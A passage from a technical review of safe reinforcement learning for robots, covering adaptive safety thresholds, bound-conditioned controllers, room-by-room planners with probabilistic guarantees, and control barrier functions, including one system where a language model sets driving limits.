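A different training method can settle the same kind of conflict in favor of the bound. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that predicts future violations and adjusts the robot's actions to keep a cautious version of that prediction below a threshold. After each training episode, the method lowers the threshold if the actual cost was over budget and raises it if the cost was under.

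In a simulated air hockey game, a low fixed threshold slowed learning and even delayed safe behavior, because the robot arm encountered too few unsafe situations. A high fixed threshold led to more violations. The moving threshold started high and settled at a lower value, which gave a good balance between learning speed and safety.

The method did badly when the robot could not meet its budget. In one task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal. When the budget was too small, the threshold fell toward zero, and the cart stayed in place, balancing the pole. A method that only penalized violations lost much less performance under the same budgets, but it set no explicit limit on violations. Günster and colleagues prefer the first method's behavior where safety is critical and the second's where partial compliance is enough. An engineer who chooses between these methods is therefore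 also deciding whether the robot will miss its target or exceed its bound when it cannot satisfy both, perhaps without the user knowing.

### One controller for many limits

The lunar controller receives 261 numbers at each step, none of which is a limit. Its limits are fixed during training, so changing the speed limit means training it again, which takes about 12 hours on one graphics card. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, avoided retraining by making the bound an input, and called the result a bound-conditioned policy.

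Their simulated four-legged robot had to use as little power as possible while moving at no less than a given speed, so the bound was a floor. During training, they drew the required speed z at random between 0 and 0.5 meters per second and showed it to the controller. A second network learned a weight λ for each combination of state s and bound z, and the controller learned to maximize

λ(s, z) × (Q_speed − V(z)) − Q_power.

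Here Q_speed is the expected total future speed, V(z) is the total the bound requires, and Q_power is the expected total future power use. The weight λ rises while the robot is too slow and falls once it is fast enough. When the weight was fixed instead, no single value worked well for every speed.

When the minimum speed set for the robot was within the training range, its average speed was at most 0.05 meters per second above that minimum. At a minimum of 0.6, just outside the range, the robot fell short, averaging 0.56. Its power penalty, which includes a term for leg collisions, rose from 361 watts at a minimum of 0.5 to 774 watts at 0.6. The robot sped up by lengthening its stride, and its legs began to collide when its strides became longer than those it had practiced.

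Within the range, the controller that handled every speed also had a larger penalty than one trained for a single speed. At 0.5 meters per second, its penalty was 361 watts, compared with 143 for a controller trained for that speed alone. Bohez and colleagues explain that different speeds call for different gaits, and that their fairly simple network probably couldn't learn enough of them.

Later work has concentrated on bounds that were not used in training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with cost budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them with budgets from 10 to 70. Simply adding the budget to the inputs worked poorly. Two standard algorithms modified in this way exceeded the unseen budgets by an average of 4 to 23, depending on the task.

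Their own method exceeded the budget by 0.3 to 3.3. It learns one set of features for the situation and action and another for the budget, and multiplies the two to estimate reward and cost under budgets it has no data for. For each budget, it then calculates the best actions within the limit and trains the controller to imitate them.

A much simpler approach blends the actions of two controllers trained for the limits nearest the requested one. With one algorithm, this did better than the new method on a four-legged running task, exceeding the limit by 0.03 on average, but on a drone task it exceeded the limit by 60. There is little reason to trust a controller at limits between those it was trained on unless it has been tested on the particular robot.

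Controllers that learn only from recorded runs face the same problem. Most still train for one fixed limit, according to *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An exception is the Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the recent history, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. In tests reported in *GAS* (2026), it broke tight limits and was too cautious under loose ones. The newer method in that paper followed the limits more closely.

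Changing several limits at once is even harder. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone with separate limits on collisions, flying too fast and flying too slowly. Under combinations of limits absent from the training data, a version of the Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the limits, and the violations grew as the combinations became less like those in the data. CORMA kept all three quantities within their limits on average, even for the most distant combinations tested.

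CORMA works by choosing a realistic reward to aim for, since an overambitious goal pushes the controller into violations. One network per limit predicts the reward that is achievable under that limit, and another network decides how much weight each prediction gets. If two equally certain networks predict 80 and 50, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the controller aims for

0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5.

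This is still above the 50 predicted for the tighter limit, so safety depends on the weighting network correctly identifying which limit matters most at the moment.

### When the limit itself is uncertain

All of these methods require someone to state the limit. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, consider a learner that has to infer it, such as a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads. The learner averages recent noisy observations of the limit and calculates a margin of error, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The limits are minimums, so adding the margin to the estimate gives a strict limit and subtracting it gives a loose one.

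They prove that, under either choice, the total reward lost relative to the best policy and the total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the guaranteed limit on the average loss per episode falls by a factor of about 10. But as with other limits on an average, episodes above the floor can offset episodes below it.

Zuo and He conclude that strict limits reduce violations but increase lost reward, while loose limits do the reverse. Their theorems support the claim about reward more clearly, because the strict version's bound on lost reward contains an extra factor that grows with the number of states and actions. The two bounds on violations are harder to rank, and with several constraints the strict version's bound can be larger. A better argument that strict limits reduce violations is that aiming above a required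 minimum leaves room for error.

A parameter τ between 0 and 1 blends the two choices:

limit used = τ × loose limit + (1 − τ) × strict limit.

Suppose the delivery robot has to return with a minimum battery reserve that nobody knows exactly. The estimate is 20% and the margin is 5 points, so the strict limit is 25% and the loose limit is 15%. With τ = 0.3, the robot aims for

0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 25 = 22%.

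If the true minimum is 21%, the blend is 1 point too high, the strict limit is 4 points too high, and the loose limit is 6 points too low. If the true minimum is 23%, the blend is 1 point too low. With four times as many observations, the margin halves to 2.5 points. If the estimate is still 20%, the same τ gives a limit of 21%.

A person can read and approve τ before training starts, unlike the lunar robot's 11.58%. τ sets how cautiously the learner treats its uncertainty about the limit, but a person cannot tell from it how often the robot will break the limit. The theorems cover only τ = 0 and τ = 1, although Zuo and He expect the analysis to extend easily to the values in between.

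## An agent crossing rooms under a planner with a formal guarantee

In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) try to calculate, before a robot sets out, how likely it is to break a bound on the way. Their planner chooses a route through a building and predicts how well the learned controller will complete it without an accident.

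The running example is a warehouse robot that delivers packages among forklifts, workers and other robots. An engineer can easily draw a map of the warehouse, but can't write down how everything in it will move around the robot. The planner therefore works from the map, and the controller learns to cross each room by trial and error in a simulator.

The map is a graph, with a point for each room and a link for each door. Designers mark some states inside each room as bad, such as collisions, and these states are the bound. For each exit of each room, the controller has a policy that learns to reach that exit, its target, without entering a bad state. Each time the robot enters a room, the planner picks an exit, and the matching policy controls the robot until it leaves.

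Nothing blocks a bad action while the robot is moving. Delgrange and colleagues point out that interfering with a trained policy might break its guarantee. A workshop version of the paper, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues), adds that a safety filter would require full models of the rooms, and those models are too large. Only training and the choice of route enforce the bound, so the design can offer at most a probability of respecting it.

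### Computing a planner from a formula

Reactive synthesis computes a controller instead of training one. Given a model of the environment and a logical formula for what should happen, an algorithm constructs a controller that satisfies the formula by design. Here the formula is ◇T, which means "eventually reach one of the rooms in T". The user doesn't have to design a reward for the whole journey, but the algorithm needs an explicit model and becomes impractical when the model is large. Delgrange and colleagues therefore apply synthesis only to the map.

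For each entry door and exit of a room, the planner needs the probability p that the policy gets the robot safely from one to the other. It then works backward from the goal, where W = 1:

W(entry door) = the largest value, over all exits, of p(entry door, exit) × W(exit).

The exit from one room is the entry door of the next. If one route crosses two rooms with p = 0.95 each and another crosses three with p = 0.98 each, their values are 0.95² ≈ 0.90 and 0.98³ ≈ 0.94, so the planner takes the longer route.

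The entry door matters because the same policy can be safe when the robot enters a room from one side but lead it into a hazard when it enters from the other. The planner therefore has to store which room the robot came from, and Delgrange and colleagues prove that it needs no other memory. This keeps the calculation small. A square grid of 49 rooms has 84 doors, so the planner has 168 cases to handle, one for each direction through each door, however complicated the rooms are.

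### A simplified model of each room

The probability p is hard to find because the policy is a neural network and a room can have far too many states to list. Delgrange and colleagues train a simplified model of the room along with the policy. An encoder maps the real states to a smaller set of model states, between 4,096 and 32,768 in the versions they tried, and the policy receives only the model state as input. The model also learns the probability of each move between model states. Because the model is finite, an algorithm can calculate exactly how well the policy does in it. The encoder must never map a bad state and a harmless one to the same model state.

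The calculation applies to the model, so its accuracy for the real room depends on how closely the model matches that room. Suppose an action in the real room leads to model state A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, while the model predicts 0.7 and 0.3. The difference is 0.1, and the transition loss L is the average of such differences over the situations the policy meets.

Since nobody knows the real probabilities, Delgrange and colleagues estimate L by running the policy in the simulator. At each step they record the probability the model gave to what happened next, then they subtract the average of these probabilities from 1. After about 15,000 steps, they can be 95% confident that L is less than the estimate plus 0.01. Computer scientists call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the 95% and "approximately" to the 0.01.

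The estimate is too high whenever the room behaves randomly. In the example, even a perfect model would give the actual outcome an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the estimated loss would be 0.48 even though the true loss is 0. According to the proof in an earlier version of the paper, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), the true loss can't be determined from samples alone, so the method estimates a larger quantity.

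The planner also uses a discounted version of p. Reaching the exit after j steps counts as γʲ instead of 1, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments. This discounted value is never higher than the probability of success, so a guaranteed lower bound on it would also be a lower bound on that probability. But the value also depends on speed, which the specification "eventually reach T" does not mention. A policy that takes 20 steps and succeeds 90% of the time has a value of 0.74, while one that takes 50 steps and succeeds 99% of the time has a value of 0.60. The planner would choose the first, even though it fails ten times as often.

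Averaged over the states the policy visits, the gap between the value in the model and the value in the real room is at most

γL / (1 − γ),

which is 99 × L when γ = 0.99. The estimated losses in the experiments were between 0.32 and 0.78, so the guaranteed gap was between about 32 and 77. Values lie between 0 and 1, so this guarantee is correct but empty. A guaranteed gap of 0.1 would take a loss of about 0.001. Moving γ closer to 1 would make the planner care less about speed, but γ = 0.999 would make the limit on the gap ten times as large for the same loss. Delgrange and colleagues themselves call the bounds "quite conservative".

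### From five rooms to one route

Suppose a route crosses five rooms and the robot fails in each with probability at most 0.02. Adding these limits shows that the probability of failure over the whole route is at most 0.10, however the failures are related. Multiplying the chances of success gives a slightly lower bound, 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, but this requires the failures to be independent, or the limit of 0.02 to hold from every state in which the robot can enter a room.

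Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, impose that stricter requirement. Each policy must reach its minimum success probability from every permitted entry state and finish in a state from which the next policy is allowed to start. They also work backwards from a requirement for the whole task to one for each subtask. If the route must succeed with probability 0.95, five equal rooms need about 0.990 each. If training can't get one room above 0.97, the other four need about 0.995, or the planner has to find another route. This is like dividing a budget over a route, where the budget is the allowed chance of failure.

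In the experiments, the planner avoided difficult subtasks and didn't train policies it didn't need. In one test, it correctly predicted that policies trained elsewhere would meet the requirement in a new environment before the agent had taken any steps there.

Delgrange and colleagues average over entry states, which is less demanding but easier to get wrong. Suppose a policy fails 20% of the time when a forklift is near the door and never fails otherwise. If a forklift is near the door in a tenth of training runs, the average failure rate is 0.02. If the planner's route always brings the robot in just as the forklift passes, the failure rate in that room is 0.20, and the failure probability of the five-room route rises from 0.096 to 0.26.

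To correct for this, they send the robot around the map with randomly chosen exits and train another network on the states in which it enters each room. They then prove that the rooms' guarantees carry over to the route, provided that training in each room covered all the states the robot will meet there. However, the theorem multiplies the rooms' average loss by a constant. The 2024 version gives a formula for this constant when the possible entry states are the same in training and on the route. It is the largest ratio between an entry state's probabilities in training and on the route, raised to the power of the number of states. A room of 20 by 20 cells has 400 positions for the robot alone. With 400 states, a ratio of 1.01 gives a constant of about 53, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 4 × 10¹⁶.

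The theory also assumes that the way the agent enters a room depends only on the door, not on what happened earlier. In the experiments, adversaries could move between rooms, and the agent kept its remaining lives or health from one room to the next. A bad crossing of one room could therefore make the next one harder, and an average for each door doesn't capture this effect.

The confidence levels for individual rooms must also be combined. To show with 95% confidence that a room's failure rate is at most 0.02, a tester needs 149 runs without a failure. If five rooms each pass this test, the confidence that all five limits hold is guaranteed only to be at least 75%. Raising that to 95% requires 99% confidence for each room, which takes 228 failure-free runs per room, or 1,140 in total. Testing the whole route directly would take only 29 failure-free runs to show with 95% confidence that its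 failure rate is at most 0.10. Testing rooms separately therefore takes far more runs for one fixed route, but it is more efficient when the planner has many routes to choose from, because the same room tests count toward all of them.

### When one room changes

Suppose a spill raises one room's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.10. The limit for the five-room route rises to 0.18 if we add the rooms' probabilities, or about 0.17 if failures are independent. If the planner can replace that room with a detour through three rooms at 0.02 each, the seven-room route has a failure probability of about 0.13, again assuming independence. The planner only has to recalculate on the map to find the detour. If nobody knows how dangerous the changed room has become, no route through it has a guarantee until someone tests the room.

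A change can also weaken the guarantee for a room that the robot never meant to leave by that side. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, give the example of a robot on slippery floors that has to get from room 4 to room 5. A proof guarantees that it arrives without hitting a wall with probability at least 0.88. The proof consists of a function C that gives every position a number:

- In the starting area, C is at most 1.
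- At the walls, C is at least 1 / (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3.
- Until the robot arrives or C reaches that level, C falls on average with every step.

A positive quantity that starts at 1 and falls on average has at most a 1 in 8.3 chance of ever reaching 8.3. The robot can hit a wall only if the quantity reaches 8.3, so it hits a wall with probability at most 0.12.

An obstacle then appears in room 2, away from the robot's path. The robot might still enter room 2, and nobody knows what would happen there, so the method counts any entry as a failure. If the lowest value of C in room 2 is m, the new guarantee is the smaller of 0.88 and 1 − 1/m. In the example it is 0.70, so m is about 3.3. The guarantee would stay at 0.88 if m were above 8.3, and there would be no guarantee if m were below 1.

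The robot may succeed as often as before, since the obstacle isn't in its way, but the proof now guarantees a lower probability of success. Any longer route that includes this leg loses about a fifth of its guaranteed probability. Lutz and colleagues report that recalculating the guarantee in this way takes about a thousandth of the computation of a new proof. However, the original proof requires a known model of how the robot moves, while the method of Delgrange and colleagues needs only a simulator.

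### Predicted and observed results

Delgrange and colleagues tested their design in a grid of nine rooms, each 20 by 20 cells, where 11 adversaries followed walls, chased the agent or moved at random. They also built an eight-room map for the video game Doom, where adversaries attacked the agent, which saw the game's images. The rooms in each environment were similar enough to share one policy per direction, so the nine-room grid needed four policies instead of 36.

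The baseline was DQN, a standard learner without a hierarchy, which received extra reward for getting closer to the goal. In the nine-room grid it learned to touch adversaries less often but struggled to reach the goal. It had three lives and five times as long as the room policies, which trained with one life. The paper tests no other hierarchical method, so the comparison is better evidence for dividing the task into rooms than for this particular way of planning.

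The table shows how well the combined system performed. The agent kept the same policies when the researchers added rooms and adversaries. The last two columns give the discounted value as calculated in the simplified model and as measured in the environment.

| Environment | Adversaries | Lives | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
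| Grid, 9 rooms | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms | 47 | 7 | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In Doom, the predictions were within 0.02 of the observed values, even with more than twice the original number of adversaries. In the grid, most predictions were far too high. The paper calls the grid predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed value and the success rate. But the theory limits the gap between the predicted and observed discounted values, and the success rate isn't discounted.

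The worst case was the nine-room grid with three lives. An agent would earn a value of 0.434 if it never failed and always arrived after 83 steps. The observed value was 0.010 with a success rate of 70%, which implies that successful runs took more than 400 steps on average. One possible reason is that an agent loses a life when it runs out of time, so an agent with lives to spare can still succeed slowly, and the room models did not include these slow successes because they were trained with one life. The gap was smaller with one life, which fits this explanation.

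The predictions were better in Doom, where the estimated losses were lower (0.32 to 0.48, compared with 0.48 to 0.78 in the grid). Two environments are too few, however, to show that a lower loss generally means a better prediction.

Planning scales to larger grids much better than the agent's success rate does. In the nine-room grid, the agent started in the corner room opposite the goal, so it had to cross at least five rooms. A success rate of 55% over five rooms is about 89% per room. At that rate, the agent would succeed about 21% of the time on a 13-room route between opposite corners of the largest grid, but it in fact succeeded 2.7% of the time, with seven lives. To succeed 90% of the time over 13 rooms, it would need a success rate of 99.2% in each.

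### What has to be learned again

How much work a change takes depends on what changes:

- For a new goal, only the planner has to start again, as in CoSHRL.
- If someone closes a door or adds a room like the existing ones, the policies still apply. The record of how the robot enters rooms may be out of date, though, because the traffic has changed.
- If a room changes inside, its policies need new tests and perhaps new training. So may the neighboring rooms, if its forklifts now arrive there at different times.
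- If the designers change what counts as a bad state, they have to retrain the policies in every room affected, because the bad states are not an input to the policy.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) shows how to extend a guarantee to tasks the controller has never seen, such as crossing an added room. The method combines the confidence limits from test runs on each sampled task with a limit on how far the sample can differ from the whole population of tasks. The guarantee then applies to a new task drawn at random from that population. A warehouse could use it for another room of the usual kind, but not for a particular room that someone has just rearranged.

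The planner can make a journey safer only by choosing a better route. It has no setting that makes the controller act more cautiously inside a room. If the best route has a success probability of 0.90 and the user requires 0.95, the only options are more training or a different map.

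## Mobile robots whose safety margin changes as they move

Unlike the warehouse robot, many mobile robots have a safety margin, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, that a planner or a learned policy can change while the robot is moving.

The margin matters because a robot can hit an obstacle even when its planned path avoids them all. One reason is that the controller strays from the path. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) describes a sweeping robot that has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. The planner finds a line of waypoints that avoids both, but the controller learned to get closer to the next waypoint rather than stay on the line, so it may leave the line and hit a cat.

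To fix this, they draw a region around each waypoint. They train a second network, V, whose value should be zero at the waypoint, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the robot takes toward the waypoint. Engineers call a function with these properties a Lyapunov function. The region contains every position where V is below a fixed level, so if V falls at every step, a robot heading for the waypoint can't leave the region. Neighboring regions overlap. The robot heads for the next waypoint as long as it is in that waypoint's region or the previous one. If it leaves the previous region before entering the next, it turns back. The planner also rejects any waypoint whose region contains an obstacle.

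In tests, V broke these conditions in up to 0.3% of cases, and Xiong and colleagues say V gives no verifiable guarantee. They also tried to push the robot off course by falsifying its position readings in a passage where it would hit a cat if it strayed more than 30 centimeters. The robot stayed within 15 centimeters of its path as long as V received correct readings. It first strayed too far when they also falsified V's readings, with errors of 4 centimeters in 60% of steps.

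The path can also run too close to obstacles. *Corridor-based Adaptive Control Barrier & Lyapunov Functions for Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (Mohammad and Bezzo, 2025) points out that planners usually minimize travel distance, so their paths pass close to corners. A controller that follows such a path with a small error will hit the corner.

### A robot approaching a wall

A control barrier function turns a margin into a rule for each action. It is a number h that is zero or more when the robot is within its bound and negative when it is outside. The rule is

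ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that someone chooses. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall.

Take a robot that is driving straight at a wall and has to stay at least 1 meter away. Let h be its distance from the wall beyond that minimum. At a speed of v, h falls by v meters every second, so the rule becomes

v ≤ αh.

At 3 meters from the wall, h is 2. The robot may then drive at up to 1 meter per second with α = 0.5, and up to 4 meters per second with α = 2. If it always drives as fast as the rule permits, h halves every 1.4 seconds in the first case and every 0.35 seconds in the second, but never reaches zero. A larger α lets the robot slow down later, but doesn't change the minimum distance at which it has to stop.

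A safety filter can apply this rule to a learned controller. If the controller proposes 1.5 meters per second and the limit is 1, the filter sends 1 to the wheels. When the robot can also steer, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. With α = 2, its initial deceleration would have to be 8 meters per second squared. If it can brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 4 meters to stop from 4 meters per second, and it hits the wall. Designers therefore have to choose an α that suits the brakes or make h depend on speed. Mohammad and Bezzo use an h that shrinks as the robot drives faster or turns toward an obstacle.

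### How fast the bound may move

Now let the planner raise the minimum distance by r meters per second while the robot is driving. This also reduces h, so the rule becomes

v ≤ αh − r.

With α = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the speed limit at 3 meters drops from 1 meter per second to 0.6. A person walking toward the robot at 0.4 meters per second would have the same effect.

If the minimum keeps rising at this rate and the robot keeps driving at its speed limit, that limit falls to zero after 1.8 seconds, when the robot is about 2.5 meters from the wall and the minimum is about 1.7 meters. From then on, the rule requires the robot to back away. If it can't reverse, the minimum reaches the robot's distance from the wall two seconds later. So for a robot that can stop but not reverse, the planner can raise the minimum no faster than αh, which shrinks as the robot gets closer to the minimum. If the robot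 can reverse, the planner can raise the minimum faster, by up to the robot's top reversing speed.

If the planner instead raises the minimum all at once, from 1 meter to 3.5, while the robot is 3 meters from the wall, h becomes −0.5 and the robot is outside its bound before it can react. With α = 0.5, the rule then makes it reverse at 0.25 meters per second, slowing as it approaches the 3.5-meter line, which it never quite reaches.

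Before tightening a bound, the planner must therefore check that the robot is already within the new bound and can stop without crossing it. A robot moving at 1 meter per second and braking at 1 meter per second squared needs half a meter to stop, so when it is 3 meters from the wall, the planner can raise the minimum distance to no more than 2.5 meters at once. To raise it to 3.5 meters, the planner must first move the robot back. The overlapping regions in "HiSaRL" serve the same purpose by letting the robot enter the next region before it leaves the last.

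Loosening a bound can't put the robot outside it, though the looser bound must still be acceptable. Changing α doesn't move the bound, so a planner can change α at any moment and h will stay positive, provided the robot can slow down quickly enough when α falls. It is therefore safer to let a learned policy set α than the minimum distance.

### A learned policy that adjusts the margin

A fixed α can leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a wall is ahead, a person is approaching from behind at 1 meter per second, and the robot has half a meter to spare beyond its minimum distance from each. With α = 0.5, the wall constraint limits the robot to 0.25 meters per second, while the constraint for the person requires at least 0.75. With α = 2, any speed from 0 to 1 is permitted at first, but the gap between the wall and the person is closing, and after half a second no speed is permitted.

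Mohammad and Bezzo trained a policy to make such adjustments. As the robot moves, their system measures the free space up to 35 centimeters to the left and right of the planned path, every 1.6 centimeters. It fits a smooth curve to each side, and the two curves form a corridor with one barrier function for each edge. A conventional model predictive controller, running ten times a second, then follows the path while obeying both barrier constraints. If it can't both follow the path closely and stay in the corridor, it follows the path less closely.

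The learned policy chooses a separate α for each side of the corridor, within limits of 0.05 and 0.25 that the researchers set. In the wall example, these values would allow speeds of 0.1 and 0.5 meters per second at 3 meters from the wall. During training, the policy lost reward when the robot was slow, when it left the corridor and when the controller could find no solution. In one simulated run, the policy raised α on the clear side of the corridor, which let the robot move away from an obstacle on the other side.

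In 225 simulations across 45 cluttered environments, the robot reached its goal 200 times (89%) with the corridor and the learned policy. The same controller without barrier rules succeeded 172 times (76%). A physical robot using the policy trained in simulation also got through a cluttered space without a collision.

The comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much the learned policy contributed. Mohammad and Bezzo had found in earlier work that barrier rules with a fixed α could be too cautious, but a corridor with a fixed α might still have done nearly as well here.

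The corridor caused all 25 failures. Its edges could cross on sharp turns, which left the controller with no solution and led to a collision. Changing α can't fix this, because no position lies inside a corridor whose edges have crossed.

### Learned skills behind barriers

In the corridor system, learning adjusts the bound and a conventional controller drives. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) uses learning at both levels, for traffic with up to 40 vehicles. Each vehicle has a high-level policy that picks a skill, such as changing lanes, and a low-level policy that carries it out. The high-level policy keeps the same skill until the vehicle completes it or runs out of time.

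At every step, the low-level policy's network outputs the settings of a small optimization problem instead of steering and acceleration. These settings include how strictly to apply the barrier rule for each nearby vehicle and road edge. The vehicle then takes the action that minimizes the problem's objective while satisfying every rule. Training can change the settings but not remove a rule, so the vehicles follow the rules from the start of training. By contrast, when the lunar robot broke a limit, it only lost reward.

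The table shows the percentage of vehicles that reached their destination in five simulated traffic scenes. The baselines are four learning methods that use neither barriers nor a hierarchy.

| Scene | Full method | Best baseline | Skills chosen at random | Road-edge rules dropped half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 99% | 48% | 94% | 91% |
| Intersection | 97% | 73% | 86% | 80% |
| Roundabout | 99% | 85% | 68% | 60% |
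| Bottleneck | 99% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Tollgate | 99% | 11% | 91% | 92% |

Heavier penalties for unsafe driving did not close the gap. In the bottleneck, one baseline's success rate rose from 9% to 58% when the researchers raised the penalty fivefold, then fell to 18% at ten times the original penalty. The best baseline's success rate dropped from 75% to 66%.

The low-level settings mattered a great deal. When the researchers fixed them at the extremes of their range, 52% of vehicles succeeded in the merging scene and none succeeded in the other four. They chose these values without knowing what would work, so a sensible fixed choice would probably have done better. Still, a barrier rule can keep a vehicle within its bound without getting it to its goal.

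Ahmad and colleagues prove that vehicles satisfying the barrier rules stay safe. The proof assumes that each limit already holds when it first applies. A planner has to check the same thing before tightening a bound. In traffic, a new limit appears whenever another vehicle comes into view, and the theorem doesn't apply if that vehicle is already too close.

The vehicles' controllers also use an approximate model of how a vehicle moves. When the researchers narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 meters, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. Some vehicles got stuck while changing lanes and ran out of time, which the theorem permits, but others hit the edge of the road, which the theorem should have ruled out. The success rates combine both kinds of failure, so we can't tell from them how often the guarantee failed.

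### Bounds set in ordinary language

Most passengers can ask for a smoother ride, but few could choose a value for α. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn such requests into settings for a simulated car on a road with unknown grip. The language model sets the limit on how far the car may stray from the center of its lane and gives a first estimate of the grip. A conventional controller does everything else. The language model revises its settings between runs, so it doesn't have to work in real time.

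The controller limits a probability instead of a distance. Let Ψ be the estimated probability that the car will stay within its lane limit over a fixed number of future steps, and let the required minimum be 0.9. The controller may choose only actions for which

expected rate of change of Ψ ≥ −a(Ψ − 0.9),

with a between 0 and 1. This is the wall rule again, with Ψ − 0.9 in place of h. If Ψ is 0.95 and a is 0.5, Ψ may fall by at most 0.025 per second on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if Ψ starts above 0.9, its average never drops below 0.9. Like other limits on an average, this is weaker than a hard bound. The researchers could not test an ordinary barrier rule for comparison, because with this lane limit it would have left the car with no permitted action.

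Tests on simulated icy roads used three language models, with a request for an aggressive ride followed by one for a cautious ride. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cautious request cut the car's average distance from the lane center by more than half and its speed by 18%. The car stayed safe in 96% to 100% of runs across all three models and both requests.

In another test, the user insisted that the icy road was dry. The language models first estimated its grip at between 0.82 and 0.90, but the true value was between 0.3 and 0.4. Measurements during the drive brought the estimates down to about 0.35, and the car stayed safe in 94% to 100% of runs. In a second run with the same false information, two of the models used the record of the first run to start from an estimate below 0.6. The third started from 0.84, but the car stayed safe every time with all three models.

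Measurements correct a false estimate more slowly when the estimate is given a low uncertainty. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the latest measurement, with less weight on the less certain value. Suppose the first estimate is 0.90 and the measurements average 0.35. If the uncertainty is 0.3 for the estimate and 0.05 for the measurements, one measurement brings the estimate down to about 0.36. If the two uncertainties are swapped, it takes 360 measurements to bring it down to 0.40, and until then the car calculates Ψ for a road with far too much grip. A language model that makes a wrong estimate from what the passenger says is therefore more dangerous if it also gives that estimate too little uncertainty. The paper's tests included both levels of uncertainty for the estimate and for the measurements.

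The guarantee also depends on the lane limit that the language model writes. If the model responded to a request for a sporty ride by setting a limit wider than the road, the car could leave the road without breaking the rule. People would need to set a maximum width for the limit.

### Changing the plan before repairing it

A barrier can also correct a path before the robot sets out. Some newer planners are generative models that learn from demonstrations to produce a whole path at once. If an obstacle was not in the demonstrations, a safety filter can push each point of the path away from it. This works for small violations, but if the obstacle blocks the whole route, the filter may leave a path that is safe but stops short of the goal.

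Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, have the planner change its route first. Their planner takes a short list of numbers, at most four, that determines the kind of path it produces, such as one that passes above an obstacle or one that passes below. Similar numbers give similar paths. The method works in two stages:

- It adjusts these numbers to increase the safety margin at the worst point of the path.
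- It then applies a barrier filter to the points of the new path that still break the bound.

Since the first path usually starts outside the bound, Zhang and colleagues use a version of the barrier rule that guarantees recovery in a finite time. When h is negative, it has to rise at a rate of at least κ|h|^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, so recovery takes at most

|h|^(1−ρ) / (κ(1−ρ)).

With κ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the robot that the planner left half a meter outside its bound returns to the bound in 2.8 seconds. Under the ordinary rule, it would keep getting closer without ever reaching it.

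The researchers tested the method on point navigation, mazes and the movements of a robot arm, with three new obstacle layouts for each.

| Method | Safe paths | Paths that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no filter | 0–38% | 50–100% |
| Three filters that only repair the path | 98–100% | 0–53% |
| Latent Barrier Steering | 100% | 82–100% |

Both stages were necessary. On the third layout, the first stage alone produced paths that nearly always reached the goal, but only 10% to 20% of them were safe. A simpler method, generating 64 paths and repairing the one with the largest margin, reached the goal in 36% of runs with the arm and in none of the others, because the paths with the largest margins tended not to complete the task.

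The first stage takes 0.35 to 4.5 seconds. This is acceptable before departure, but a robot moving at 1 meter per second could travel up to 4.5 meters in that time. The guarantee covers only the planned path, not errors in following it or collisions between an obstacle and the rest of the arm. A sweeping robot given a safe path could still swing wide of it and hit the cat, so the controller needs its own barrier.

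### What the guarantee needs

A barrier rule keeps a robot within its bound only if the robot moves as its model predicts. If the robot from the wall example is on a slope that adds 0.1 meters per second toward the wall, and it drives at its limit with α = 0.5, it ends up 20 centimeters inside the minimum distance. With α = 2 it ends up only 5 centimeters inside, because it corrects errors more strongly. The lower α looks more cautious but works worse here. Engineers can allow for the slope by subtracting 0.1 from the speed limit, which slows the robot only slightly, but they have to know the worst slope beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues mention robust barrier functions as a general way to allow for model errors.

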